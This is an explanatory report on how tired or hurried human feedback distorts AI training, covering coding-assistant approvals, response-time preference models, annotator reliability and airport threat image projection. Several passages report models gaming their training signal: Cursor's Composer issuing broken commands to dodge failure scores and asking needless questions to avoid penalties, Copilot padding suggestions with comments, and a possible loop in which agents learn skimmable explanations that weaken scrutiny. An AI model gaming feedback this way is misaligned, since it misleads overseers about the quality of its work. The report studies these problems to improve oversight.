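An approval permits a command to run, but it trains the model only if the developer uses the record for training. Anthropic describes these approvals as permissions, not as training rewards. It examined sessions from users who had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis, but that consent does not mean that each click becomes a reward. Approvals can also affect later actions without any training. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in an earlier test, auto mode's classifier had detected the danger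 but wrongly treated something in the session, such as an earlier approval of a similar action, as the user's consent.

If a developer did train on approvals, each one would provide very little information about danger. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, and users rejected 30 of the 1,000 but caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they would approve 970 requests, about 8.6 of them dangerous. An approved request would have a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% before review. The 30 rejections would be more informative, because about 4.5% of the rejected requests would be dangerous.

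In Anthropic's analysis of real sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions that its safety systems had flagged included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. A separate model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical. Still, treating every approval in these sessions as a success would reward some actions that harmed the user.

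### How poor oversight could train the next model

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. Users have to pursue a goal, follow the agent's plan, remember what it has done, judge each step as an expert would and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. They respond by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Over time, they may also lose the skills needed to notice mistakes.

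They then describe how this could affect training. A tired user quickly approves an explanation that reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success, and training makes fluent, confident and easily skimmed explanations more common. Those explanations give the next user less reason to think, so users approve with even less thought. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever users approve incorrect actions.

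Wen and colleagues found that training on imperfect approval made mistakes harder for people to see, which supports one step of the loop. Anthropic's experiment offers some support for another step, the decline in scrutiny over a session. No study has yet followed tired users' approvals through training and found a worse agent at the end, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop only as a possibility.

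Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the argument that the problem will fade because users might learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. That explains why adapting could be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations might help, but users rarely study explanations closely, and the explanations can be wrong.

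Mitchell and colleagues propose asking people for fewer, more important decisions, grouping related actions for review, and enforcing breaks. Auto mode follows the first idea, although Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that developers should train on approvals only after checking them against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the agent. They suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue, which would be an early sign of the loop.

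### Training on accepted and rejected code

Developers of coding tools already train models on users' approvals. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept.

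In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns the model 0.75, a rejected one costs it 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best when it shows only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The team releases a new version to users, collects their responses and is ready to train again within two hours. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain came from fewer unwanted interruptions, which was the team's aim and which programmers are well placed to judge.

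Hurried acceptances could teach the model to show suggestions that careful readers usually reject. If programmers who read a certain type of suggestion closely accept it 20% of the time, the expected reward is −0.05 and the model learns to hide it. But if half of all programmers are too busy to read it closely and accept it 40% of the time, the overall acceptance rate is 30%, the expected reward is +0.05, and the model learns to show it to everyone.

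GitHub found another kind of shared bias in its coding assistant, Copilot. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. People readily accept a suggestion that saves a few keystrokes, even though it helps very little. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters remain in the code. Separately, an early version trained with reinforcement learning learned to pad suggestions with comments, so the team penalised unnecessary ones.

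Cursor has extended its approach to Composer, an agent that makes larger changes to a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company uses users' reactions to the agent's work as feedback and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

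Composer also learned to exploit the way the company recorded feedback. The team had been discarding examples in which the agent issued a broken command, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. The team fixed this by counting those examples as failures. At another point, the agent began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

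In these documented cases, feedback made a working system worse because of how the company scored missing or incomplete responses, not because users were tired. They show how quickly training can lead a model to exploit a gap in its training signal. If users stop checking a certain kind of change late in the day, that would create another gap, which the company might find harder to notice than a drop in the number of edits.

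### What very large numbers of clicks can correct

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that Composer's training signal is noisy and requires large batches of data, but their results suggest that it still works. Even when most people click without thinking, a small share of considered responses can produce a reliable signal if there are enough of them.

In a hypothetical comparison of two styles of suggestion, A and B, only 10% of users read what they see, and they accept A 40% of the time and B 30% of the time. Everyone else accepts 35% of both. The overall rates are 35.5% for A and 34.5% for B. With 1,000 trials of each style, a developer could not distinguish this one-point gap from chance, because the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points. With a million trials of each, the standard error is below 0.07 points, so the developer could be confident that users who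 read the suggestions prefer A.

The calculation depends on inattentive users accepting both styles at the same rate. If they instead accept A 34% of the time and B 36%, perhaps because B looks tidier at a glance, the overall rates become 34.6% and 35.4%. After the same million trials, the developer would be equally confident that B is better.

Large numbers of clicks are therefore most useful for questions on which quick reactions are a fair guide, such as whether a suggestion interrupted someone or matched what they were about to type, and least useful for faults that hurried users tend to overlook. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done. That is convincing when a mistake stops the program from running. But insecure code may work for months, and Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour.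 The edit stays in place during that hour and the user does not complain, so it counts as a success in training.

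## Using response time and operator condition to weigh feedback

Most datasets of human preferences record which option a person chose but not how long the choice took, so a reflex click counts as much as a considered one. Several research teams want to use response times to measure how strongly people prefer what they choose. Others want to weight decisions according to the operator's reliability, tiredness or stress. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated people, and time pressure can make response times misleading.

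### Quick choices and strong preferences

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product they see. The skips alone don't show whether a customer dislikes a product mildly or strongly. But people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so the time before each skip helps distinguish the two.

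In the drift-diffusion model of preferences, the drift $v$ is the difference in value between the two options, and the boundary $a$ is the person's caution. With the boundary at 1, someone with a drift of 2 picks the preferred option 98.2% of the time, and someone with a drift of 3 picks it 99.8% of the time. It would be hard to tell them apart from a hundred choices each. But their mean decision times are 0.48 and 0.33, and a hundred timed choices would usually be enough to detect that difference.

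To combine the two kinds of data, Li and colleagues code each choice as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, then divide the mean choice by the mean decision time:

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}} = \frac{\tanh(va)}{(a/v)\tanh(va)} = \frac{v}{a}$$

If everyone is equally cautious, this ratio ranks preferences by strength. The team calculates it for each pair of options and uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature of an option matters to the person. Their learning program keeps asking questions and discarding the least promising options until one is left or time runs out.

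The researchers tested the program with three existing datasets of people's choices and response times. They fitted the model to each participant and used it to simulate that participant's answers to the program's questions. The program found the best option more often with both choices and response times than with choices alone. The researchers warn that response times may be less reliable from crowdworkers, whose attention varies.

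Li and colleagues' formula needs several answers to the same question, but developers who train reward models often have only one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a method for that situation. It begins with a rough reward estimate $r_0$, fitted to choices alone, and a prediction $t$ of the mean decision time for each comparison. It then searches for the final reward difference $r$ that minimises the average of

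$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,r_0 - r\,t\big)^2$$

where $Y$ is the choice, coded as before, and $T$ is the time it took. A simpler formula without the middle term would turn any error in the predicted time directly into an error in the reward. The middle term cancels most of that error.

In their largest test, Sawarni and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 text-to-image examples. They used an existing scoring model in place of people's preferences and generated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. Their method estimated the rewards more accurately than training on choices alone. In a smaller simulation, it cut the mean squared error by about 50% when the boundary was 2.5 but by only 29% when it was 0.5, which represents less cautious people, as hurried operators often are.

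### What a deadline does to the estimate

Sawarni and colleagues set the boundary to 1 in their main analysis. They show that an unknown boundary matters little if it is constant, because it rescales every preference by the same factor. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise uses one fixed boundary for everyone. A deadline that applies to only some of the decisions breaks the assumption of a constant boundary.

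The values in the table below are calculated from the model, not measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes that a deadline halves the boundary and leaves the preference unchanged.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| True preference, $v$ | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary, $a$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preferred option chosen | 88% | 73% |
| Mean choice | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 | 0.23 |
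| Preference inferred from choices and times | 1 | 2 |
| Preference inferred from choices alone | 1 | 0.5 |

A program that fixes the boundary at 1 estimates the hurried person's preference at twice its true strength, even though the person now chooses less consistently. A program that ignores response time estimates the preference at half its true strength.

Either mistake can reverse a ranking. Suppose raters compare answers A and B separately with the same reference answer, and their true preferences over the reference are 1.5 for A and 1 for B. If they judge A without a deadline and B under one, the program that uses response times estimates 1.5 for A and 2 for B, so it wrongly ranks B first. If the deadline applies to A instead, the program that uses only choices makes the same ranking error because it estimates 0.75 for A and 1 for B.

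Recording the deadline would correct this error. The developer could estimate a separate boundary for each deadline and multiply the ratio by that boundary, which in the table gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. The developer could measure how much a deadline lowers the boundary by asking similar raters the same questions with and without the deadline.

Li and colleagues also tested an older formula in which the boundary cancels out. If $P$ is the share of people choosing the preferred option,

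$$v = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}} \times \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}}$$

For the hurried person in the table, this gives $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5} = 1$, the correct value. But it performed less consistently than the simple ratio in their simulations, and it too needs repeated answers to the same question.

Neither correction helps if operators lean towards one answer before they look. The security analyst's running total in the earlier example starts 0.25 units towards "dismiss". For a real alarm with a drift of 1, the ratio is 0.70 when the boundary is 1 and −0.44 when haste reduces it to 0.5. Multiplying by the correct boundary changes −0.44 to −0.22, which is still negative, so the real alarm is still read as false.

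Habit causes a similar problem. Suppose one doctor reads each drug alert for four seconds and overrides 90% of them, while another closes every alert after one second without reading it. With overrides coded as −1, the ratios are −0.2 and −1, so the second doctor's preference appears five times as strong. This method could therefore give the most weight to the clicks that involved the least thought, such as when a doctor dismisses the same alert again for the same patient.

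Response time must also be measured from when the operator first sees the case. If it is measured from when the software raises an alert, it includes time the case spent in the queue, and security analysts would appear to have weaker preferences on busy days.

### When the boundary is unknown

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the boundary from response times. Very fast answers are rare when people are cautious, so the researchers use the frequency of such answers to locate the boundary. They can then estimate a group's average preference even if each anonymous person answers only one question.

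They tested this on choices that 98 people had made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences estimated from each person's full set of choices. Their method scored about 0.998 and the choice-only method about 0.994, where 1 means that the estimate weighs money and delay in exactly the same proportions as the target. The improvement is small, and the experiment did not vary time pressure.

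The method assumes that everyone shares one boundary. If boundaries differ, the estimate moves towards the lowest one in the group as the data grow, so a hurried minority can determine the value used for everyone. Echenique and colleagues call such hidden differences "not harmless" and recommend estimating a boundary for each group when the developer knows which answers belong together, for example because they came from the same task or interface. Recorded deadlines could also define the groups.

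*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest within a group, such as one rater's answers or one session, so it doesn't need to estimate a boundary. It then trains the reward model to give the faster comparisons larger score differences. A deadline that speeds up a whole session can leave the order within it much the same, but if the deadline changes halfway through, the developer has to split the session.

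In simulations where some groups were faster than others, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. It failed on real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers and where response times were not a useful measure of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this was because the workers also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings, which lengthened the recorded times. Work such as triage or prescribing involves many similar interruptions.

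The same training method did work when the team replaced response time with agreement among the four people who judged each comparison, raising the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. This suggests the method may help when raters' errors are random. But when pressure pushes raters towards the same wrong answer, they agree more, and the method would treat their shared mistake as a strong preference.

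### Reliability by operator and condition

Another approach is to measure how often each operator is right in each condition and weight the decisions accordingly. Such estimates should separate the two kinds of mistake, because haste may affect them differently. The earlier example of the analyst who leans towards "dismiss" shows why. If one alarm in ten is real, that analyst's decisions imply the following:

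| Analyst's decision | Chance the alarm is real, unhurried | Chance the alarm is real, hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 58% | 33% |
| Dismiss | 2.4% | 6.3% |

A hurried escalation is still useful evidence because it more than triples the chance that the alarm is real. A hurried dismissal lowers that chance only from 10% to 6.3%. A developer could train the model on these probabilities instead of recording every dismissed alarm as certainly benign. Discarding hurried decisions would throw away the informative escalations.

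In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates from their answers alone when several people judge the same cases. Their method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so if a whole hurried team shares a bad habit, its members can appear accurate. Testing raters on cases with known answers avoids that problem, but developers would need enough of these cases for every condition they want to distinguish, because an analyst who is accurate at ten in the morning may not be at the end of a night shift.

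### Choosing annotators by mood and fatigue

*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Coimbra, proposes considering operator condition before collecting a label. In active learning, people label the examples that are expected to improve a model most. Mortágua's software ranks the available annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and sends each example to the most suitable one.

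The annotators were simulated, with moods that rose and fell over the day depending on whether they were morning or evening types. Fatigue lowered their performance by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another. Across five datasets, on subjects ranging from wine quality to breast cancer, accounting for mood and fatigue reduced labelling errors and the model's uncertainty, but improved the trained model's accuracy less.

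The simulation assumes that fatigue causes errors and gives the software the annotators' fatigue levels, so it shows only that this information would be useful if that assumption is true. Andersson and colleagues found no such effect of fatigue in Swedish nurses within an ordinary working day. If real annotators resemble those nurses, the software would turn away people whose labels are as good as anyone's.

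This method suits paid raters better than operators, because a company can send a comparison to another rater, but a doctor usually can't hand over an alert at night. A developer could still give less weight to labels from tired operators, but those labels may cover an unusually large share of the urgent cases, as with the Swedish nurses' late calls.

### Heart rate, breathing and self-reports

Wearable devices could detect strain without asking the operator. Nicole, Giguère and colleagues tested this in *Validating Stress Induction for Spaceflight Scenarios* with 120 people who carried out several simulated control tasks at once. They randomly assigned participants to time pressure alone, time pressure with a disturbing noise, or time pressure while others evaluated them. Each person completed a stressful scenario between two easier ones.

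Breathing rate and self-reported stress were higher in the stressful scenario. Heart rate differed between that scenario and the easier ones only among people who were being evaluated. A developer who relied on heart rate alone could therefore miss the effect of a deadline, even though the system could have recorded the deadline itself.

These results concern stress, not the quality of decisions. Even with a perfect stress detector, a developer wouldn't know how to correct a label, because acute stress has no known consistent effect on people's choices. The developer could use the detector to help select decisions for review, then check whether people with faster breathing made more mistakes.

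Collecting such data from employees raises legal problems. Systems that monitor workers in Europe must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The AI Act bans most workplace systems that infer emotions from biometric data, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Its introductory text excludes physical states such as fatigue from the definition of "emotion", but how the ban applies to stress is less clear.

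Asking operators how tired they are is less intrusive, but it works only if they can answer honestly without losing work. If tired raters get fewer tasks, a rater paid by the task has a reason to claim to be rested. Suppose operators are tired for 30% of their decisions and admit it for half of those. About 18% of the decisions marked "rested" would come from tired people, and the developer would give less weight to labels from operators who admitted being tired while trusting labels from those who hid it.

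NASA encourages American pilots to report safety problems by removing names from their reports, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations reported this way. A developer could similarly encourage operators to report fatigue by keeping the reports from managers and using them only to adjust training data. Deadlines and queue lengths are safer to collect because they describe the workload more than the operator. Hours on shift are also easy to record, but they can be a poor measure of how well someone is making decisions.

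### Feedback that users offer and feedback that systems request

The reliability of feedback may also depend on who decides when to give it. Coroiu and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 44 people at a German research institute. Participants sorted objects from crates that a humanoid robot delivered and collected. They could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot had kept enough distance from the people and other robots around it. The system prompted 21 participants for feedback after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt, while the other 23 could open the feedback screen whenever they liked.

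| | Requested by the system | Offered by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of responses | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Average share positive | 93% | 78% |

Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Feedback that users volunteered reflected those answers better than feedback the system requested. The difference was 1.0 on the scale of the team's statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9. The team also found weak evidence that volunteered feedback was more sensitive to how close the robot had come to colliding with the person. They found no clear difference in mental workload or in the time people spent on each response.

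The design of the requests may explain part of the difference. They appeared just after a successful delivery, which may have put people in a good mood and distracted them from an earlier near miss. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so participants could reasonably say the distance was "sufficient" even if they had felt uneasy.

The researchers had to exclude four people who gave no feedback to make the comparison, but a system that waits for feedback must also work for such people in practice. The experiment did not vary time pressure. A worker who is struggling to keep up may not stop to report a robot that comes too close, so voluntary feedback could disappear when it would be most valuable. Combining a feedback button with a few requests at random times would help developers estimate what busy workers leave unreported. Coroiu and colleagues did not train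 a robot on either kind of feedback, so the experiment doesn't show which would produce a safer robot.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

All these methods try to separate what operators want from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour $\pi$:

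$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the operator's behaviour, $\pi$. For any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour, so the observer cannot rule out any reward function, however much behaviour they see.

Suppose a doctor overrides every alert after midnight. Three explanations fit the log equally well. The doctor may want to override the alerts and be perfectly rational, may want to heed them but always do the opposite of what they want, or may have no preference and click "override" automatically.

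Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. "The doctor wants to do whatever the doctor does" is a very simple explanation, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation, in which the doctor cares about patients but closes boxes by habit when tired, is more complex. Reversing both what the doctor wants and how the doctor acts on it produces another explanation about as simple as the realistic one. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

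*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for comparisons. In its model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

$$\ell = \beta\,(v_A - v_B) + \eta$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the values of the options, $\beta$ is the rater's attention and $\eta$ is a default tendency to pick A. If raters choose A 73% of the time, $\ell$ is 1. Attentive raters with no default ($\beta = 1$, $\eta = 0$) would have to prefer A by 1. But the raters could also prefer B by 1 and have a default of 2 towards A. More comparisons of the same kind would fit both explanations equally well.

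Response times narrow down the explanations for a person's choices only with further assumptions. In the drift-diffusion model, a rested person with a weak preference and a tired person who processes a strong preference slowly can have the same drift rate. If they are also equally cautious, the model predicts the same choices and response times for both.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that researchers may be able to identify people's preferences by observing how their behaviour changes in different environments. A developer could test this by randomly assigning deadlines to raters, but to interpret the results, the developer would have to assume that a deadline changes raters' caution and not what they want. That assumption conflicts with Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that working conditions can change strained raters' preferences.

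Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong. Developers can't get these assumptions from observation, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning from people is hopeless. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, which suggests that they already share many of these assumptions.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the argument applies to learning both the reward and the model of behaviour from a single stream of data. Developers can often add a second stream. If they assume that a drug alert is meant to prevent harm, the patient's outcome is evidence about whether overriding the alert was a mistake. If they assume that people judge better with more time, asking a doctor to review their own hurried decisions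 when calm can show which ones they would reverse.

Patient outcomes and later reviews can both be misleading about whether an override was sound. A patient may recover despite a reckless override, and a calm reviewer may not know what the doctor saw at the bedside. When a doctor stands by an override that a reviewer rejects, the developer still has to decide whose judgment the model should learn.

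## Testing operators with planted cases and later review

Developers can give operators cases with known answers, which avoids some arguments about whose judgment to trust. Airports already do this with screeners, the security officers who check X-ray images of passengers' bags for weapons and bombs. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* notes that screeners decide within seconds. Nearly all the bags they see are harmless.

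### False weapons in real bags

Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The software typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the false item. If it didn't, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. A screener's hit rate is the share of false items they detect. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

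Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to measure one screener's skill. Reliability is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences in skill instead of luck. In the first half-year, a score based on 93 images had a reliability of 0.7. If a score has reliability $r$, a score based on $k$ times as many images has a reliability of

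$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The average screener saw 345 images in half a year, which gives a reliability of about 0.9. But a developer measuring each screener in each hour of an eight-hour shift would have only about 43 images for each hour, and the reliability would drop to about 0.52. Pooling 400 screeners would be better, because it would provide about 17,000 images for each hour, enough to detect even a small average decline late in the shift. Buser and colleagues did not report hit rates by hour. Screeners at this airport also changed position about every 20 minutes, which may limit the effects of a long watch.

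The team then compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. A screener whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. The scores therefore help distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how many real threats screeners catch, because hit rates were higher on projected images than in the covert tests.

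One reason may be that some of the false items look false. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The ratings implied that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the item to loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% when it had added it to a bag. Screeners who learn to spot these flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Familiarity with the images may also raise scores. The average hit rate in Buser and colleagues' data rose over the four years, and they could not tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than from seeing the same images again.

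### Missing what is rare

Even a rested screener with plenty of time tends to miss rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people in a simulated baggage task missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from the mobile game Airport Scanner, in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones.

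Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets became rare. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, but the true figure is probably lower, because the largest shifts came from small studies, a pattern that can arise when researchers publish mainly striking results. People did not become reliably worse at distinguishing targets from other objects. The team found no clear difference between professionals and novices.

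Combining several screeners' decisions will not remove these errors, just as it will not remove misses late in a long watch. Screeners can also miss things when they are neither tired nor hurried, so a developer who fully trusted every decision from a quiet, well-staffed morning would still be training on labels that lean towards "clear".

The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback can therefore strengthen the bias, although it is usually a good way to train experts.

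### How planted cases change the search

Planted threats make threats more common, which may change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one experiment, 81 students searched arrays of letters for a T or an O, both of which were rare. The researchers then mixed in planted trials that always contained a target, with one letter appearing in 80% of them and the other in 20%.

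| Target letter | Detected without planted trials | Detected with planted trials |
|---|---|---|
| Common in planted trials | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Uncommon in planted trials | 66.9% | 69.9% |

These figures cover only the real trials. Chance could explain the small gain for the uncommon letter. In a related eye-tracking experiment, people looked more at shapes resembling the letter that appeared often in planted trials. Feedback on the planted trials improved detection, perhaps because it showed people targets they had missed instead of repeatedly confirming that nothing was there.

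Searching for letters is much simpler than searching a suitcase, but if screeners behave similarly, an airport's choice of false items affects which real ones its screeners find. Bombs made up at least 60% of the false images at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. The airport's overall hit rate could therefore be a poor guide to how often its screeners would detect an unusual knife.

This side effect does little harm to the measurement if an airport always plants cases, because screeners then make their ordinary decisions under the same conditions as the test. If the airport tests screeners for a month and then stops, detection may fall below the measured rate. The developer also has to remove planted items from the training data or give them their true labels. Otherwise, the log could pair a "threat found" decision with the image of a harmless bag.

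Planting cases does not always help operators. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detection and false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases improved detection no more than having two people screen each X-ray. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it added nothing. Staff may also resent the tests. Bassetti (2018) observed airport security workers and, in *Airport security contradictions*, describes how a change involving threat image projection had unforeseen effects that could increase their resistance.

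### Turning a decision into a probability

A screener's error rates turn a decision into a probability, as they did for the security analyst. Let $\pi$ be the share of bags that hold a threat, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the share of harmless bags that cause a false alarm. After a screener clears a bag, the chance that it holds a threat is

$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{clear}) = \frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

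Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 bags hold a threat, far more than at a real airport, and that screeners wrongly flag 10% of harmless bags. They then clear 8,910 of the 9,900 harmless bags. If they detect 90% of the threats, they also clear 10 dangerous bags, so a cleared bag has a 0.11% chance of holding a threat. If detection falls to 60%, they clear 40 dangerous bags and the chance rises to 0.45%.

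This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, as it might if fatigue made screeners worse at recognising threats. But detection could also fall because screeners become more reluctant to raise an alarm, as in the prevalence effect. The false-alarm rate would then fall too, to about 1% under the standard model of such decisions, in which the evidence for a threat follows a bell curve.

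| Screeners | Threats detected | False alarms | Chance of a threat after "clear" | Chance of a threat after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At their best | 90% | 10% | 0.11% | 8.3% |
| Worse at recognising threats | 60% | 10% | 0.45% | 5.7% |
| More reluctant to raise an alarm | 60% | 1% | 0.41% | 37% |

The hit rate is the same in the last two rows, but an alarm from reluctant screeners is more than six times as likely to be right. Projecting false items onto real bags does not measure the false-alarm rate. Buser and colleagues could not calculate it because the system only counted how many ordinary bags screeners had rejected, and many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Some airports instead show screeners pre-recorded images of complete bags, including harmless ones, which lets them measure both rates.

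The simplest way to train on these probabilities is to replace the usual label of 0 for "harmless" or 1 for "threat" with a number in between. If the label is $q$ and the model's estimate is $p$, training minimises the average of

$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

For a single bag, this is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. A bag that a poorly performing screener clears would get a label of 0.0045 instead of 0.

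But the probabilities in the table are calculated with the same 1% starting chance of a threat for every bag. Suppose one kind of bag always holds a threat. Screeners at their best raise an alarm for 90% of these bags, which are labeled 0.083, and clear the other 10%, which are labeled 0.0011. The average label is about 0.075, so the model would learn that this kind of bag is probably harmless.

A better method is to have the model estimate the chance of a threat, $p$, and use the error rates to predict the screener's decision. The predicted chance of an alarm is

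$$s = ph + (1-p)f$$

Training then adjusts $p$ until $s$ matches the recorded decisions, which happens when

$$p = \frac{s-f}{h-f}$$

Suppose screeners raise an alarm for 60% of bags with a certain appearance. If they detect 90% of threats and their false-alarm rate is 10%, the model learns that 62.5% of such bags hold a threat. If they detect only 60% of threats, with the same false-alarm rate, the same decisions imply that every such bag holds a threat. The developer can therefore use decisions from both good and bad conditions, as long as the log records which error rates apply to each decision.

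The method fails when the average hit rate doesn't show that screeners miss a particular kind of weapon. If they almost never recognise a new kind, they raise alarms for bags that contain it about as often as for harmless ones. For these bags, $s$ is then about equal to $f$, and the model learns to treat them as safe. To correct this, the airport would have to plant images of that weapon and measure the hit rate for those images separately.

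### Later review and eventual outcomes

Planted cases show how often operators make mistakes, but not which of their real decisions were wrong. A developer can look for those wrong decisions by asking experts to judge past cases again or by checking how the cases turned out.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, compared judgments made during live work with later judgments of the same cases. Over nine months, they slipped 100 breast X-rays into the routine work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. Half of the X-rays showed a cancer. One radiologist read each X-ray, and together they missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 X-rays in a session of about three hours and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed during live work, seven were found by all six radiologists. The false alarm rate was 20%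 during live work and 27% in the later session, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results suggest that later review can correct many missed findings, but they do not show that extra time or rest caused the improvement. The radiologists had read the original X-rays in batches, hours or days after the hospital took them, so the live work was not an emergency. In the later session, they knew they were in a study and that their answers would not affect patients. Half of the X-rays in that session showed a cancer, compared with about 1% during live work. Evans and colleagues think this change in prevalence is the most likely explanation for the improvement.

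A reviewer's answer may depend partly on the other cases in the pile. A pile of mostly suspected mistakes may lead reviewers to find more mistakes, while a pile of almost entirely harmless cases could lead them to miss what the operators missed. A developer could plant cases with known answers in the pile, measure the reviewers' error rates, and treat the reviewed labels as probabilities too.

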